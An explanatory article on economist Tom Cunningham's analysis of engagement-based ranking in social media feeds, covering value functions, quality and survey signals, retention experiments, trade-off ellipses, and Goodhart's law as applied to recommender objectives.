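# Tom Cunningham on engagement-based ranking and the alignment of recommender systems

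## Who is Tom Cunningham, and how does a feed rank content by engagement?

Tom Cunningham is an economist and data scientist who worked at Facebook and then at Twitter, and has since written about how social media companies decide what their users see. The companies use recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the items in each person's feed. Most large platforms rely mainly on engagement-based ranking. They estimate how likely a user is to click on, like, comment on or share each item, and put the most likely ones near the top. Cunningham's main claims are that this method keeps people coming back but also promotes clickbait and other poor material, and that companies can correct part of the problem by scoring items for quality and asking users what they think of them.

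### Career and writings

Cunningham has a doctorate in economics from the London School of Economics and was an assistant professor in Stockholm before moving into industry. According to his CV, he worked at Facebook from 2015 to 2020 and at Twitter from 2021 to 2022, on subjects including content moderation, experiment design and company strategy. He resigned from Twitter in November 2022. He was a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute and became a resident fellow in June 2023, according to its *Resident Fellow* page. The institute is a nonprofit for people who work on the safety and quality of online platforms. Later in 2023 he moved to OpenAI, where he worked first in data science and then in economic research. Since 2025 he has worked at METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems.

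Two investigations by the US House of Representatives quoted Cunningham's work. The House Judiciary Committee's report on competition in digital markets drew on his October 2018 memo, which analyzed how Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger competed with one another for users. A former employee told the committee's staff that Cunningham's work in particular "was guiding Mark's views" on growth, referring to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The memo is about network effects rather than ranking, but it suggests that Cunningham knew what the company's leaders cared about. The other investigation was into the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The document that quoted him appears to be a 122-page staff draft on social media, which the January 6 committee left out of its final report, as Hendrix (2023) recounted in *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*.

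His views on ranking are in four pieces of writing, three of them his own:

- Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) consists of six observations about how platforms order content and what they are trying to achieve, with a mathematical appendix.
- Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* (August 2023) is an independent evaluation of the experiments that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran on its users around the 2020 US election.
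- Cunningham's *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (October 2023) is an essay on the geometry of choosing between two goals. He had first presented the material at a conference at MIT in 2021.
- Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues' *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (February 2024) is a paper by ten authors, and it came out of a workshop. A journal version with an eleventh author followed in 2025.

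The workshop paper began as 20 propositions that the group drafted from public information and personal experience. Eighteen people then spent eight hours refining them and looking for consensus in an off-the-record conversation. They represented seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and former employees of an eighth platform also took part. Jonathan Stray, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that the authors kept the discussion private and published the best public evidence they could find for each point of agreement. That evidence includes academic papers, company blog posts, news reports and the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

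This is a sensible way to make trade secrets public, but where the participants agreed on something and no public evidence exists, outsiders have only their word for it. Stray also told Hendrix that the group wanted to give special attention to cases where a change is good for both the company and its users, so the paper may well include more of these cases than a random sample of ranking experiments would.

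The paper's conclusions are also joint. All ten authors reviewed the text, four of them listed LinkedIn or Pinterest as their employer, and the workshop's organizers, including Cunningham, made the editorial decisions. A claim in the paper is therefore weak evidence of Cunningham's own views, unless he has also written it elsewhere.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

The first of Cunningham's six observations is that platforms rank content primarily by the predicted probability of engagement. Facebook is the easiest example to follow because Meta publishes its own account of the steps in its ranking.

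The system first collects candidate posts. From a user's own connections, it gathers new or newly active posts from friends, Pages the user follows and Groups the user has joined, leaving out anything Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. Most people have far more of these posts than they could read in one sitting, so the order matters a great deal.

The system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It takes in thousands of signals, such as how often the user comments on videos, how many comments the post already has, and how long other people have spent looking at it. More than 100 statistical models turn these signals into estimates. One model estimates the chance that the user will comment, another the chance that they will share, and another how long they will watch. Two users with the same friends can get quite different estimates for the same post.

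The system then has to boil all these estimates down to one number per post. The formula that does so is the value function. Cunningham and colleagues describe its core as typically a linear combination, which is to say a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. A real platform's formula often has hundreds more terms, or weights that vary with context.

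Finally, the system sorts the posts by score. Facebook adjusts the order so that one Page or Group does not fill several places in a row, then adds recommended posts from strangers, and then adds ads.

Cunningham observes that Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit all moved to ranking primarily by predicted engagement, often from a simple chronological feed. In the interview with Hendrix, Stray guessed that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Stray's co-author Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta, emphasized that engagement terms still dominated, with some quality signals added. These statements are compatible, because how much the added signals matter depends on their weights.

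### An invented example

Suppose a platform predicts only likes and comments, and gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 5. It has two posts to show to one user. All the numbers here are made up.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Engagement score | P(low quality) | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

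On engagement alone, post A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 and post B scores 0.06 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.31, so B ranks first. If the platform also predicts whether a post is low quality and subtracts 0.3 times that prediction, A loses 0.03 and B loses 0.18. A then ranks first, with 0.17 to B's 0.13.

Only the formula has changed. The user, the posts, and the predictions of likes and comments are the same as before, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. Any penalty weight above 0.22 would put A first. Giving comments less weight could also put A first. If a comment counted the same as a like, A would beat B by 0.12 to 0.11 without a quality term. Better machine learning makes the probabilities more accurate, but it does not determine how much weight the company should give a comment.

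### What a platform can measure

A company might use many metrics in such a formula besides likes, comments and a quality prediction. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available metrics into six groups.

Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, including clicks, likes, shares, and time spent watching or lingering. Downvotes also count, so engagement does not imply approval.

Retention measures people's active choice to use the platform, rather than their response to any particular item. It can be measured, for example, by the number of people who open the platform on a given day (daily active users) or in a given month. If someone scrolls for an hour tonight, that hour counts as engagement, while retention depends on whether they open the app again tomorrow.

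A quality score rates an item on a scale with a clear good end and bad end, regardless of who is looking at it. Examples include scores for spam, toxicity and nudity. Some scores come from paid raters, some from software trained on the raters' judgments, and some from fixed rules. The authors also include scores for an item's origin, so a copied post can count as low quality even if the original is well written.

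Surveys come in two forms. An item-level survey is a question about one post, such as "is this item worth your time?" The answer can clarify what a click leaves ambiguous. In the authors' example, a user who likes a photo of a celebrity at an awards show might like the show, the artist or the dress. Few users see such questions, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer, as they do for clicks, and the prediction can then go into the value function. A user-level survey is a question about the whole experience or general attitudes, such as how satisfied users are with the platform or whether they experienced harassment in the past week. Because the answer isn't about a particular post, it is much harder to use for ranking posts.

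User controls are settings that change what appears in future, such as "see less like this", blocking an account or muting a word. The authors class a "like" as engagement because a control directly affects the feed, while a like is a social act that other people can see. Controls are always available, and a small number of people use them heavily, whereas a survey typically goes to a random sample. Controls and engagement are therefore open to manipulation in a way that a random survey is not.

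### Four meanings of "the platform maximizes engagement"

Critics of social media often say that platforms maximize engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company has objectives at four levels, and that the sentence means something different at each. Cunningham had set out much the same hierarchy in his essay on trade-offs, where he paired each level with the decision it governs. Put together, the two accounts look like this:

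| Level | What the company chooses | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | How many staff work on what | Daily active users, revenue, how common rule-breaking content is |
| Team goal | Which projects to pursue | Change in views, daily users or quality over 6 to 12 months, compared with a holdout |
| Launch test | Which new features to release | Change in clicks, views or quality over 1 to 2 weeks |
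| Value function | Which items to show | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A holdout is a random group of users who do not receive a team's new features. The company compares them with everyone else to see the effect of six months or a year of changes.

The的claim that "the platform maximizes engagement" is close to literally true of the value function, apart from the added terms. For launch tests, it means that a feature goes out to everyone if it raises clicks or views for a week or two. For team goals, it means that a team succeeds if people who received its features are more active months later than people in the holdout. Cunningham thinks the claim is wrong about the company as a whole, where it would mean that the chief executive steers by clicks and comments. He says leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a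 small increase in retention.

A former product manager at Facebook told the staff of the House Judiciary Committee that "the only metric is getting another minute." This and Cunningham's description can both be accurate accounts of the same company, though they sound contradictory, because Cunningham is describing what executives want and the product manager is describing what a product team had to deliver.

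A company that wants retention gives its teams and software other targets partly because retention is slow and hard to trace. No single post makes a person come back next month, and a two-week test is too short to show who has drifted away. Cunningham and colleagues report that finding the weights in the value function that lead to the most retention takes many large, long experiments, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Data from ordinary use gives more precise estimates, but with bias that is hard to remove, because users who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways. They found no consensus on the best method. The substitute targets can fail. For example, a feature that gets more clicks for two weeks but slowly annoys people into leaving would pass the launch test and do badly against the holdout a year later.

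### What it means to align a recommender

Aligning a recommender system means making what it optimizes match what its users value on reflection and what society values. This goes beyond removing bad posts. The Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains that content moderation deals with what should not appear on a platform, but does not settle which of the remaining thousands or millions of items people should see.

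The words "on reflection" are there because people do not always endorse what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that ranking algorithms typically optimize for what economists call revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from behavior. Someone may open every video of a car crash and still wish the feed had fewer of them. The mention of society is there because a feed also affects people who are not looking at it. After careful thought, a user might still want more posts that insult some group of people, and members of that group would have reason to object.

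The four levels make alignment harder than it looks in the invented example, where an engineer could fix the order of two posts by adding one term to the formula. Showing post A in place of post B also loses the platform three expected comments for every hundred views and gains it only four likes, which is a clear loss of engagement by the platform's own weights. If the launch test measures only engagement, the better formula will never reach users.

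## Does engagement-based ranking give users what they want?

People do not always endorse what they click on, so a platform that ranks by predicted clicks can make things worse for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest eat too many chips and offers more. Testing whether a feed serves its users therefore requires other measures, and the available ones are whether people keep coming back, how others judge the quality of the posts, and what users say in surveys. Engagement-based ranking does well on return visits and worse on quality, while the survey results are mixed.

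### Do people come back?

Cunningham's second observation is that engagement-based ranking increases retention. In experiments that compare it with a chronological feed, Cunningham writes, users with ranked feeds consistently return more and spend more time on the platform. Several companies told the 2024 workshop that they had kept groups of users on chronological feeds, and that the drop in use lasted for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues cite three public results:

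- In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. The time they spent had fallen by 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the experiment ended.
- In 2020 Meta repeated the experiment as part of its election research. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.
- Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016. Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that these users had about 38% fewer impressions (views of posts) per day.

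These effects are very large for an industry that considers a gain of a fraction of a percent a success. But they are only effects on time spent and views. The claim that people also come back on more days is based mainly on what the companies told the workshop.

The experiments compared each company's full ranking system, including its quality terms and other adjustments, with "chronological" feeds that usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. Some of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore come from parts of the formula unrelated to engagement. The experiments also measured only the effect on viewers. If everyone moved to a chronological feed, people would post differently. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* lists "spammy" posting among the known drawbacks of such feeds, since the newest post is always at the top.

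Some kinds of engagement seem to matter more for retention than others. Workshop participants thought the most valuable kinds take time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment rather than a short one, or following an account after seeing its post. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to a ranking that had been based on clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported a long-term increase in retention.

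### Is the most engaging content any good?

Cunningham's third observation is that engagement is negatively related to quality. He writes that the most popular content on many platforms is full of clickbait, spam, scams and misinformation, and that companies can raise retention further by adding quality predictions to the ranking formula.

Much of the evidence comes from inside Facebook. In 2019 Jeff Allen, later a co-author of the workshop paper, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by Facebook's own scoring system. Allen also found that people outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement. A 2020 analysis used survey answers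 instead of quality scores. Users called a larger than average share of posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, "bad for the world" and a smaller than average share "good for the world".

Workshop participants said the negative relationship was often large, though it did not appear everywhere. It was especially strong for sharing, and some participants had found it stronger for political and health content.

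The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure from the posts users see. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of four kinds of post: engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, dull and bad. Engagement and quality are then unrelated. The platform ranks on both, so users never see the dull and bad posts. Of the posts they see, half of the engaging ones are good, and all of the dull ones are. An analyst with only this data would conclude that engaging posts are worse, although the ranking formula alone produced the pattern.

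Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can mislead in the opposite direction. The ranked feed's quality terms push bad posts down, so it can show fewer of them than the chronological feed even if its engagement terms favor them.

What a feed has shown users in the past also limits what the company can learn about demand. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed by showing a random group of them more videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged them to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign. The researchers explain that the platform had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on how they would respond. The campaign provided that data, and the system then recommended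 more such videos. Their measurements fit this explanation, but it would be odd to treat the extra engagement as evidence of what these users wanted, since they stayed up after being advised to go to sleep.

Experiments that change the quality terms avoid much of the selection problem. Facebook gave a random group of users a formula with fewer of these terms. Dropping the penalties for clickbait and ad farms (sites that exist mainly to carry advertising) had the biggest impact. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active.

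YouTube made the reverse change and lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the level in the holdout group.

Both results support Cunningham, though in each case a launch test of a week or two would have seemed to contradict him. But they are thin evidence. The two-year Facebook result became public through a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the YouTube result through one by the investor John Doerr. Cunningham and colleagues also don't say how large Facebook's eventual decline was.

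Users may not eventually tire of everything a quality score penalizes. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Six weeks may be too short to see a recovery like YouTube's. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, and that higher engagement does not necessarily mean higher welfare.

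### Why do chronological feeds look worse?

Two sets of results seem to contradict the claim that engagement favors bad content. In Meta's 2020 experiments, the chronological feed increased the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" impressions was about 8% higher for users with a chronological feed than for other users.

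Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in both cases included quality terms. The feeds they were compared with had few engagement or quality terms, so the comparison cannot show what the engagement terms do by themselves. To test that, a company would have to rank one group's posts on engagement alone. Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms is the nearest public example. The results do suggest that a chronological feed is a poor remedy for low-quality content, because users lose the quality terms along with the engagement terms.

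A company can derive quality scores from engagement if it looks at who engages as well as how many people do. A political insult may get thousands of likes from one side, while a helpful comment is more likely to get some from both. Ranking that rewards this kind of wide appeal is called bridging-based ranking. In 2020 Facebook researchers found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than comments popular with a uniform one. Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users write corrections to posts, prioritizes notes that appeal across whatever division matters most for the post. The company's researchers found that these notes were rated more helpful and corrected false information better.

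Dislikes can work the same way. Facebook found that an account's total negative reactions from a diverse set of people were a good indicator of whether it posted low-quality content.

### How do platforms learn what users would say?

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys, and several had built models to predict how users they had not surveyed would answer.

Instagram staff made a similar point in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), a reply to critics of engagement-based ranking. They wrote that platforms use many signals, including surveys and how recent a post is. They also said that Instagram will not recommend sensationalist or misleading content however much engagement it attracts, and that it aims for "user value" rather than the longest possible visit. This is consistent with Cunningham's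 claim that platforms rank primarily by engagement, and the staff did not say how much weight surveys get.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the use of surveys as recommendation signals is "far from pervasive". Surveys take more work than recording clicks, and they interrupt people, so companies may use them to gauge general opinion without putting the answers into the ranking.

Survey answers are also scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that their survey appears on about 0.5% of video views. Users respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys, so there is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

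Predictions from such data are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. They help little with any single post, but a company ranks so many posts that even a weak signal can improve results on average. The same model's accuracy can also differ between subjects, such as cats and politics.

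Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often seen answers change when a survey asked whether a post would anger other people, rather than whether it angered the user. They also found it hard to get ratings below 4 out of 5 when asking whether a post was "worth your time", because that is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three more grades of praise in between. Companies have a lot of freedom in choosing what to ask, and Facebook chose its questions for purposes beyond learning users' tastes. Those purposes are relevant to its demotion of content.

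Users could say what they want more directly through controls such as "see less like this", but on most platforms only a few percent use any control other than following accounts. The rest aren't necessarily content. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default.

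The few people who do use controls provide valuable information. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook described a model that predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. When the company used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

### Do users object to sensitive content?

Cunningham writes that users often like sensitive content, his term for material such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech. He says companies have run many experiments asking users about it directly. The results were mixed, he writes, and companies were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about it. If he is right, ranking by survey answers would leave much of this content in the feed.

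The best public test concerns partisan speech on Twitter. Smitha Milli (also a co-author of the workshop paper) and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

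Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets picked by Twitter's ranking to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's ranking also favored political tweets with more anger and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. This looks like evidence against Cunningham, since the algorithm promoted partisan content that users wanted less.

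The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

Cunningham's observation holds up fairly well. People objected to hostility toward their own group much more than to hostility toward their opponents, so a feed ranked by their answers would still contain plenty of hostility. Political tweets scored lower than posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, but users can like them less without disliking them.

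The simulation used only about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter's ranking had selected half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit did not test attitudes to nudity or bad language.

Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, they greatly reduced such hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. At least in this small pool, a ranking could follow users' stated wishes and also serve a social goal.

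### Does ranking by survey answers raise retention?

Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this correlation, but companies have since published several field tests.

In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their system predicted the chance of a positive answer for each video, then boosted videos above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a test on over 10 million users that was based on a question about their interests. Kuaishou's engineers asked users whether they were satisfied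 with a video, and tested the method in two settings.

| Test | Question | Length | Retention | Users' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Likely to return for more like this? | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% (± 0.026) | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% |
| Meta | Does it match your interests? | Not given | "Improved", no figure | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
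| Li and colleagues | Satisfied with this video? | 7 days | +0.042% and +0.043% | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53% |

An increase of 0.030% is three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the margin of error extends almost to zero. The gains in what users say are much larger than the gains in how often they return. None of the three teams reports a loss of engagement. Watch time rose by about half a percent at Kuaishou, and Meta reports a 5.2% increase in total engagement. *USM* (2024), a paper on using surveys to limit bad experiences, describes a similar improvement in users' reactions after a launch, with 2.57% fewer dislikes and 1.75% fewer reports, but these figures do not measure retention.

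This is the kind of public evidence that was missing in 2024, but it covers only short-term effects. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos looked like a failure at three weeks and a success at three months, so a gain after one or two weeks could also reverse. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-run value for users. Companies also have more reason to publish tests that worked, and the best result from a large batch of experiments tends to overstate the true effect.

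Bakhshi and colleagues also compared how well answers to different survey questions predict whether someone will return the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time without any survey answers, and 83% of the time with an answer to the question about returning. The question about interests made no significant difference, although Meta says ranking by it improved retention. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left the accuracy at 78%. A company that chose its questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop that question, which comes closest to asking what users value on reflection.

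## How much does the choice of objective change what a feed shows?

When a company adds or drops a survey question, users notice only if the new score puts different posts at the top. If people nearly always finish the videos they later call worthwhile, ranking by either measure gives much the same feed. Cunningham made this idea precise in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, where he advises drawing an ellipse to show the combinations of two goals that a company can reach by changing one weight. The shape of the ellipse shows how much the weight matters.

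### Deriving the ellipse

Suppose a platform predicts two outcomes for each item, x₁ and x₂, such as likes and comments. Cunningham assumes the predictions follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Both have a mean of zero, so a positive value is above average. Their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, and their correlation is ρ.

The platform gives each item a score and shows the items above a cutoff:

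v = x₁ + w·x₂

Only the first outcome counts when w = 0, and a unit of each outcome counts the same when w = 1. The platform always shows the same share of items, so the cutoff moves whenever w changes.

How much of x₁ the platform ends up with depends on how closely x₁ tracks the score. With normal distributions, the average x₁ among the items that pass the cutoff is proportional to the covariance of x₁ and v, divided by the standard deviation of v. These are:

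Cov(x₁, v) = σ₁² + wρσ₁σ₂

SD(v) = √(σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2wρσ₁σ₂)

Multiplying the average by the share of items shown gives the total, X₁. The same steps give X₂:

X₁ = γ(σ₁² + wρσ₁σ₂) / √(σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2wρσ₁σ₂)

X₂ = γ(wσ₂² + ρσ₁σ₂) / √(σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2wρσ₁σ₂)

The constant γ depends only on the share of items shown, so it stays the same as w varies.

The curve is easiest to see when both standard deviations are 1. Then X₁ = γ(1 + wρ)/S and X₂ = γ(w + ρ)/S, where S² = 1 + w² + 2wρ. Squaring and combining the two gives

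X₁² + X₂² − 2ρX₁X₂ = γ²(1 − ρ²)S²/S² = (1 − ρ²)γ²

The weight w cancels out, so every choice of w gives a point on the same ellipse. This ellipse has the same shape as the contour lines of the original distribution, so a data scientist can plot the items and read the trade-off from the shape of the cloud of dots.

The essay prints the constant on the right with the wrong sign, as a multiple of ρ² − 1. That number is negative, so no point could satisfy the equation. The constant also wrongly includes a factor of σ₂²/σ₁², which equals 1 in the case above. Neither error affects the conclusion.

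### Tight and loose trade-offs

The only part of the ellipse that matters to a company is the Pareto frontier, where it can raise one outcome only by lowering the other. Cunningham calls a trade-off tight if changing the weight barely moves the result, and loose if it moves the result a lot. The table uses γ = 1, which is a choice of units, and standard deviations of 1.

| Correlation ρ | X₁ and X₂ at w = 0 | X₁ and X₂ at w = 1 |
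|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 and 0.80 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 and −0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

If the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.8, a platform that switched from ignoring the second outcome to giving it equal weight would lose only 5% of the first, and most of the same items would stay at the top. At a correlation of −0.5, the platform would lose half of the first outcome, and the second would rise from −0.5 to 0.5. Choosing items at random would give zero on both, so at this correlation a platform that ignored the second outcome would do worse on it than chance.

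The same mathematics applies to launch tests, with new features in place of items. If the features that raise clicks almost always raise daily users too, the company will launch the same ones whichever metric it uses. This assumes that one feature's effect doesn't depend on which others the company launches.

### What happens to a goal outside the score?

When the score gives the second outcome no weight (w = 0), the formula for that outcome becomes X₂ = γρσ₂. The platform could get at most γσ₂, by ranking on the second outcome alone, so an outcome left out of the score reaches a fraction ρ of its maximum. A correlation of 0.8 gives 80% of the maximum, while a negative correlation gives less than random selection would.

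Cunningham offers the ellipse as a tool for product decisions, so reading this as a result about alignment is an inference from the model. On this reading, x₁ is what the algorithm optimizes and x₂ is something people value that nobody put into the formula. If the two are negatively correlated, optimizing x₁ tends to lower x₂ even if nobody intends it.

Suppose engagement (x₁) and quality (x₂) have a correlation of −0.5, a figure invented for illustration. Ranking on engagement alone gives a quality of −0.5. Giving quality a weight of w = 0.2 raises this to −0.33 and lowers engagement by only 2%. A weight of 0.5 raises quality to zero, the level of a random feed, and lowers engagement by 13%. A small weight reduces engagement very little because engagement peaks at w = 0, where the curve is flat. If the model is roughly right, a platform that gives an important goal no weight could therefore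 make substantial progress on it with little loss of engagement.

Changing a ranking formula can also help achieve a goal that the formula leaves out. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) used data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed real value to the user, and weighted the other five reactions by their correlation with it. They then used weights estimated from one month of data to rank the next month's links. Compared with the weights Facebook used at the time, which counted each reaction other than a like as five likes, theirs put less misinformation and better news sites near the top, although the formula didn't include misinformation or news quality. The ranking was simulated, so the study couldn't measure how users or publishers would have responded.

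### Engagement, quality and retention together

The appendix to *Ranking by Engagement* extends this reasoning to Cunningham's other claims. In his summary, he says all six observations can be expressed as covariances between properties of content, such as how retentive, engaging and good it is. Pareto frontiers follow from the covariances.

The essay claims that demoting low-quality content increases retention, even though quality has a zero or negative correlation with engagement and engagement has a positive correlation with retention. Cunningham called this combination "somewhat surprising" and noted that the correlations are not transitive. Glide Publishing Platform, which sells software to publishers, quoted the essay on this point in a July 2023 blog post.

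The ellipse formulas show how this can happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engagement has a correlation of −0.3 with quality and 0.5 with retention, and that quality has a correlation of 0.3 with retention. The platform ranks by engagement plus w times quality.

| Weight on quality | Engagement | Quality | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
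| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Retention rises as engagement falls. In general, a little weight on quality raises retention whenever

ρ(quality, retention) > ρ(engagement, quality) × ρ(engagement, retention)

Here the right-hand side is −0.15, so quality would help even if it were uncorrelated with retention. Higher-quality posts are less engaging, which lowers retention somewhat. If they still bring people back as often as other posts do, something else about them must make up for the loss, and a score based on engagement alone misses it. Real gains are far smaller than those in the table.

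Cunningham's fourth observation is that sensitive content, unlike clickbait, is often both engaging and retentive. A company that changed its goal from engagement to retention could therefore fix its clickbait problem and still show plenty of partisan abuse. To show less of that abuse, it would have to add another factor to the score.

### Why company goals matter more than ranking weights

Cunningham argues that trade-offs are less rigid higher up in a company, where people set goals and assign staff instead of choosing posts. An engineer who changes a ranking weight takes the posts, features and teams as given, but a chief executive can change all of them. Under what economists call the Le Chatelier principle, responses are larger when fewer things are fixed.

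Suppose team A works on a product that mainly affects metric X, and team B on one that mainly affects metric Y. If the company's goal is X, A produces 10 units of X and 2 of Y, while B produces 3 and 9. If the goal changes to Y, each team can shift one unit from X to Y, so A produces 9 and 3 and B produces 2 and 10. The company's total changes only slightly, from 13 X and 11 Y to 11 X and 13 Y. But if it also moves half of A's staff to B, and output is proportional to staff, the total becomes 7.5 X and 16.5 Y.

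Cunningham concludes that a new company goal mainly moves effort between teams and only secondarily changes what each team does. He calls this "a purely geometric argument" and says he has not derived a formula for the combined frontier. The argument depends on teams being specialized, because if both teams affected the two metrics in the same proportions, moving people between them would achieve nothing. A company can also change direction through its ranking weights, as Facebook did in 2018 when it adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a metric. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require records of staffing and results.

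### How well do the assumptions hold?

The derivation requires predictions to be normally distributed. This matters most for extreme values, because a feed takes its posts from the top of the ranking. Cunningham also simulated uniform distributions, which have no tails, and Laplace distributions, which have fatter tails than the normal. The frontiers were "relatively egg-shaped", and he considers them close enough to ellipses.

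Cunningham did not try power laws, under which extreme values are much more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows why they are dangerous. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the measure as the true goal plus an error, and examines how the correlation between measure and goal changes as selection narrows to the items with the highest measured scores. If the errors are normal and independent of the goal, the correlation among these items fades extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it can turn negative. An enormous score then probably comes from an enormous error, so pushing the measure higher leads to worse results on the true goal.

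Their rough rule for such cases is that selecting less than about the top half of the items can be counterproductive when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that picks a few dozen posts from millions is selecting far less than the top 1%.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, the goal keeps rising with the measure as long as the goal varies more than the error, an outcome they call benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, so pursuing the measure drives the goal down to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same reasoning about tails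 to the objectives of general-purpose AI systems.

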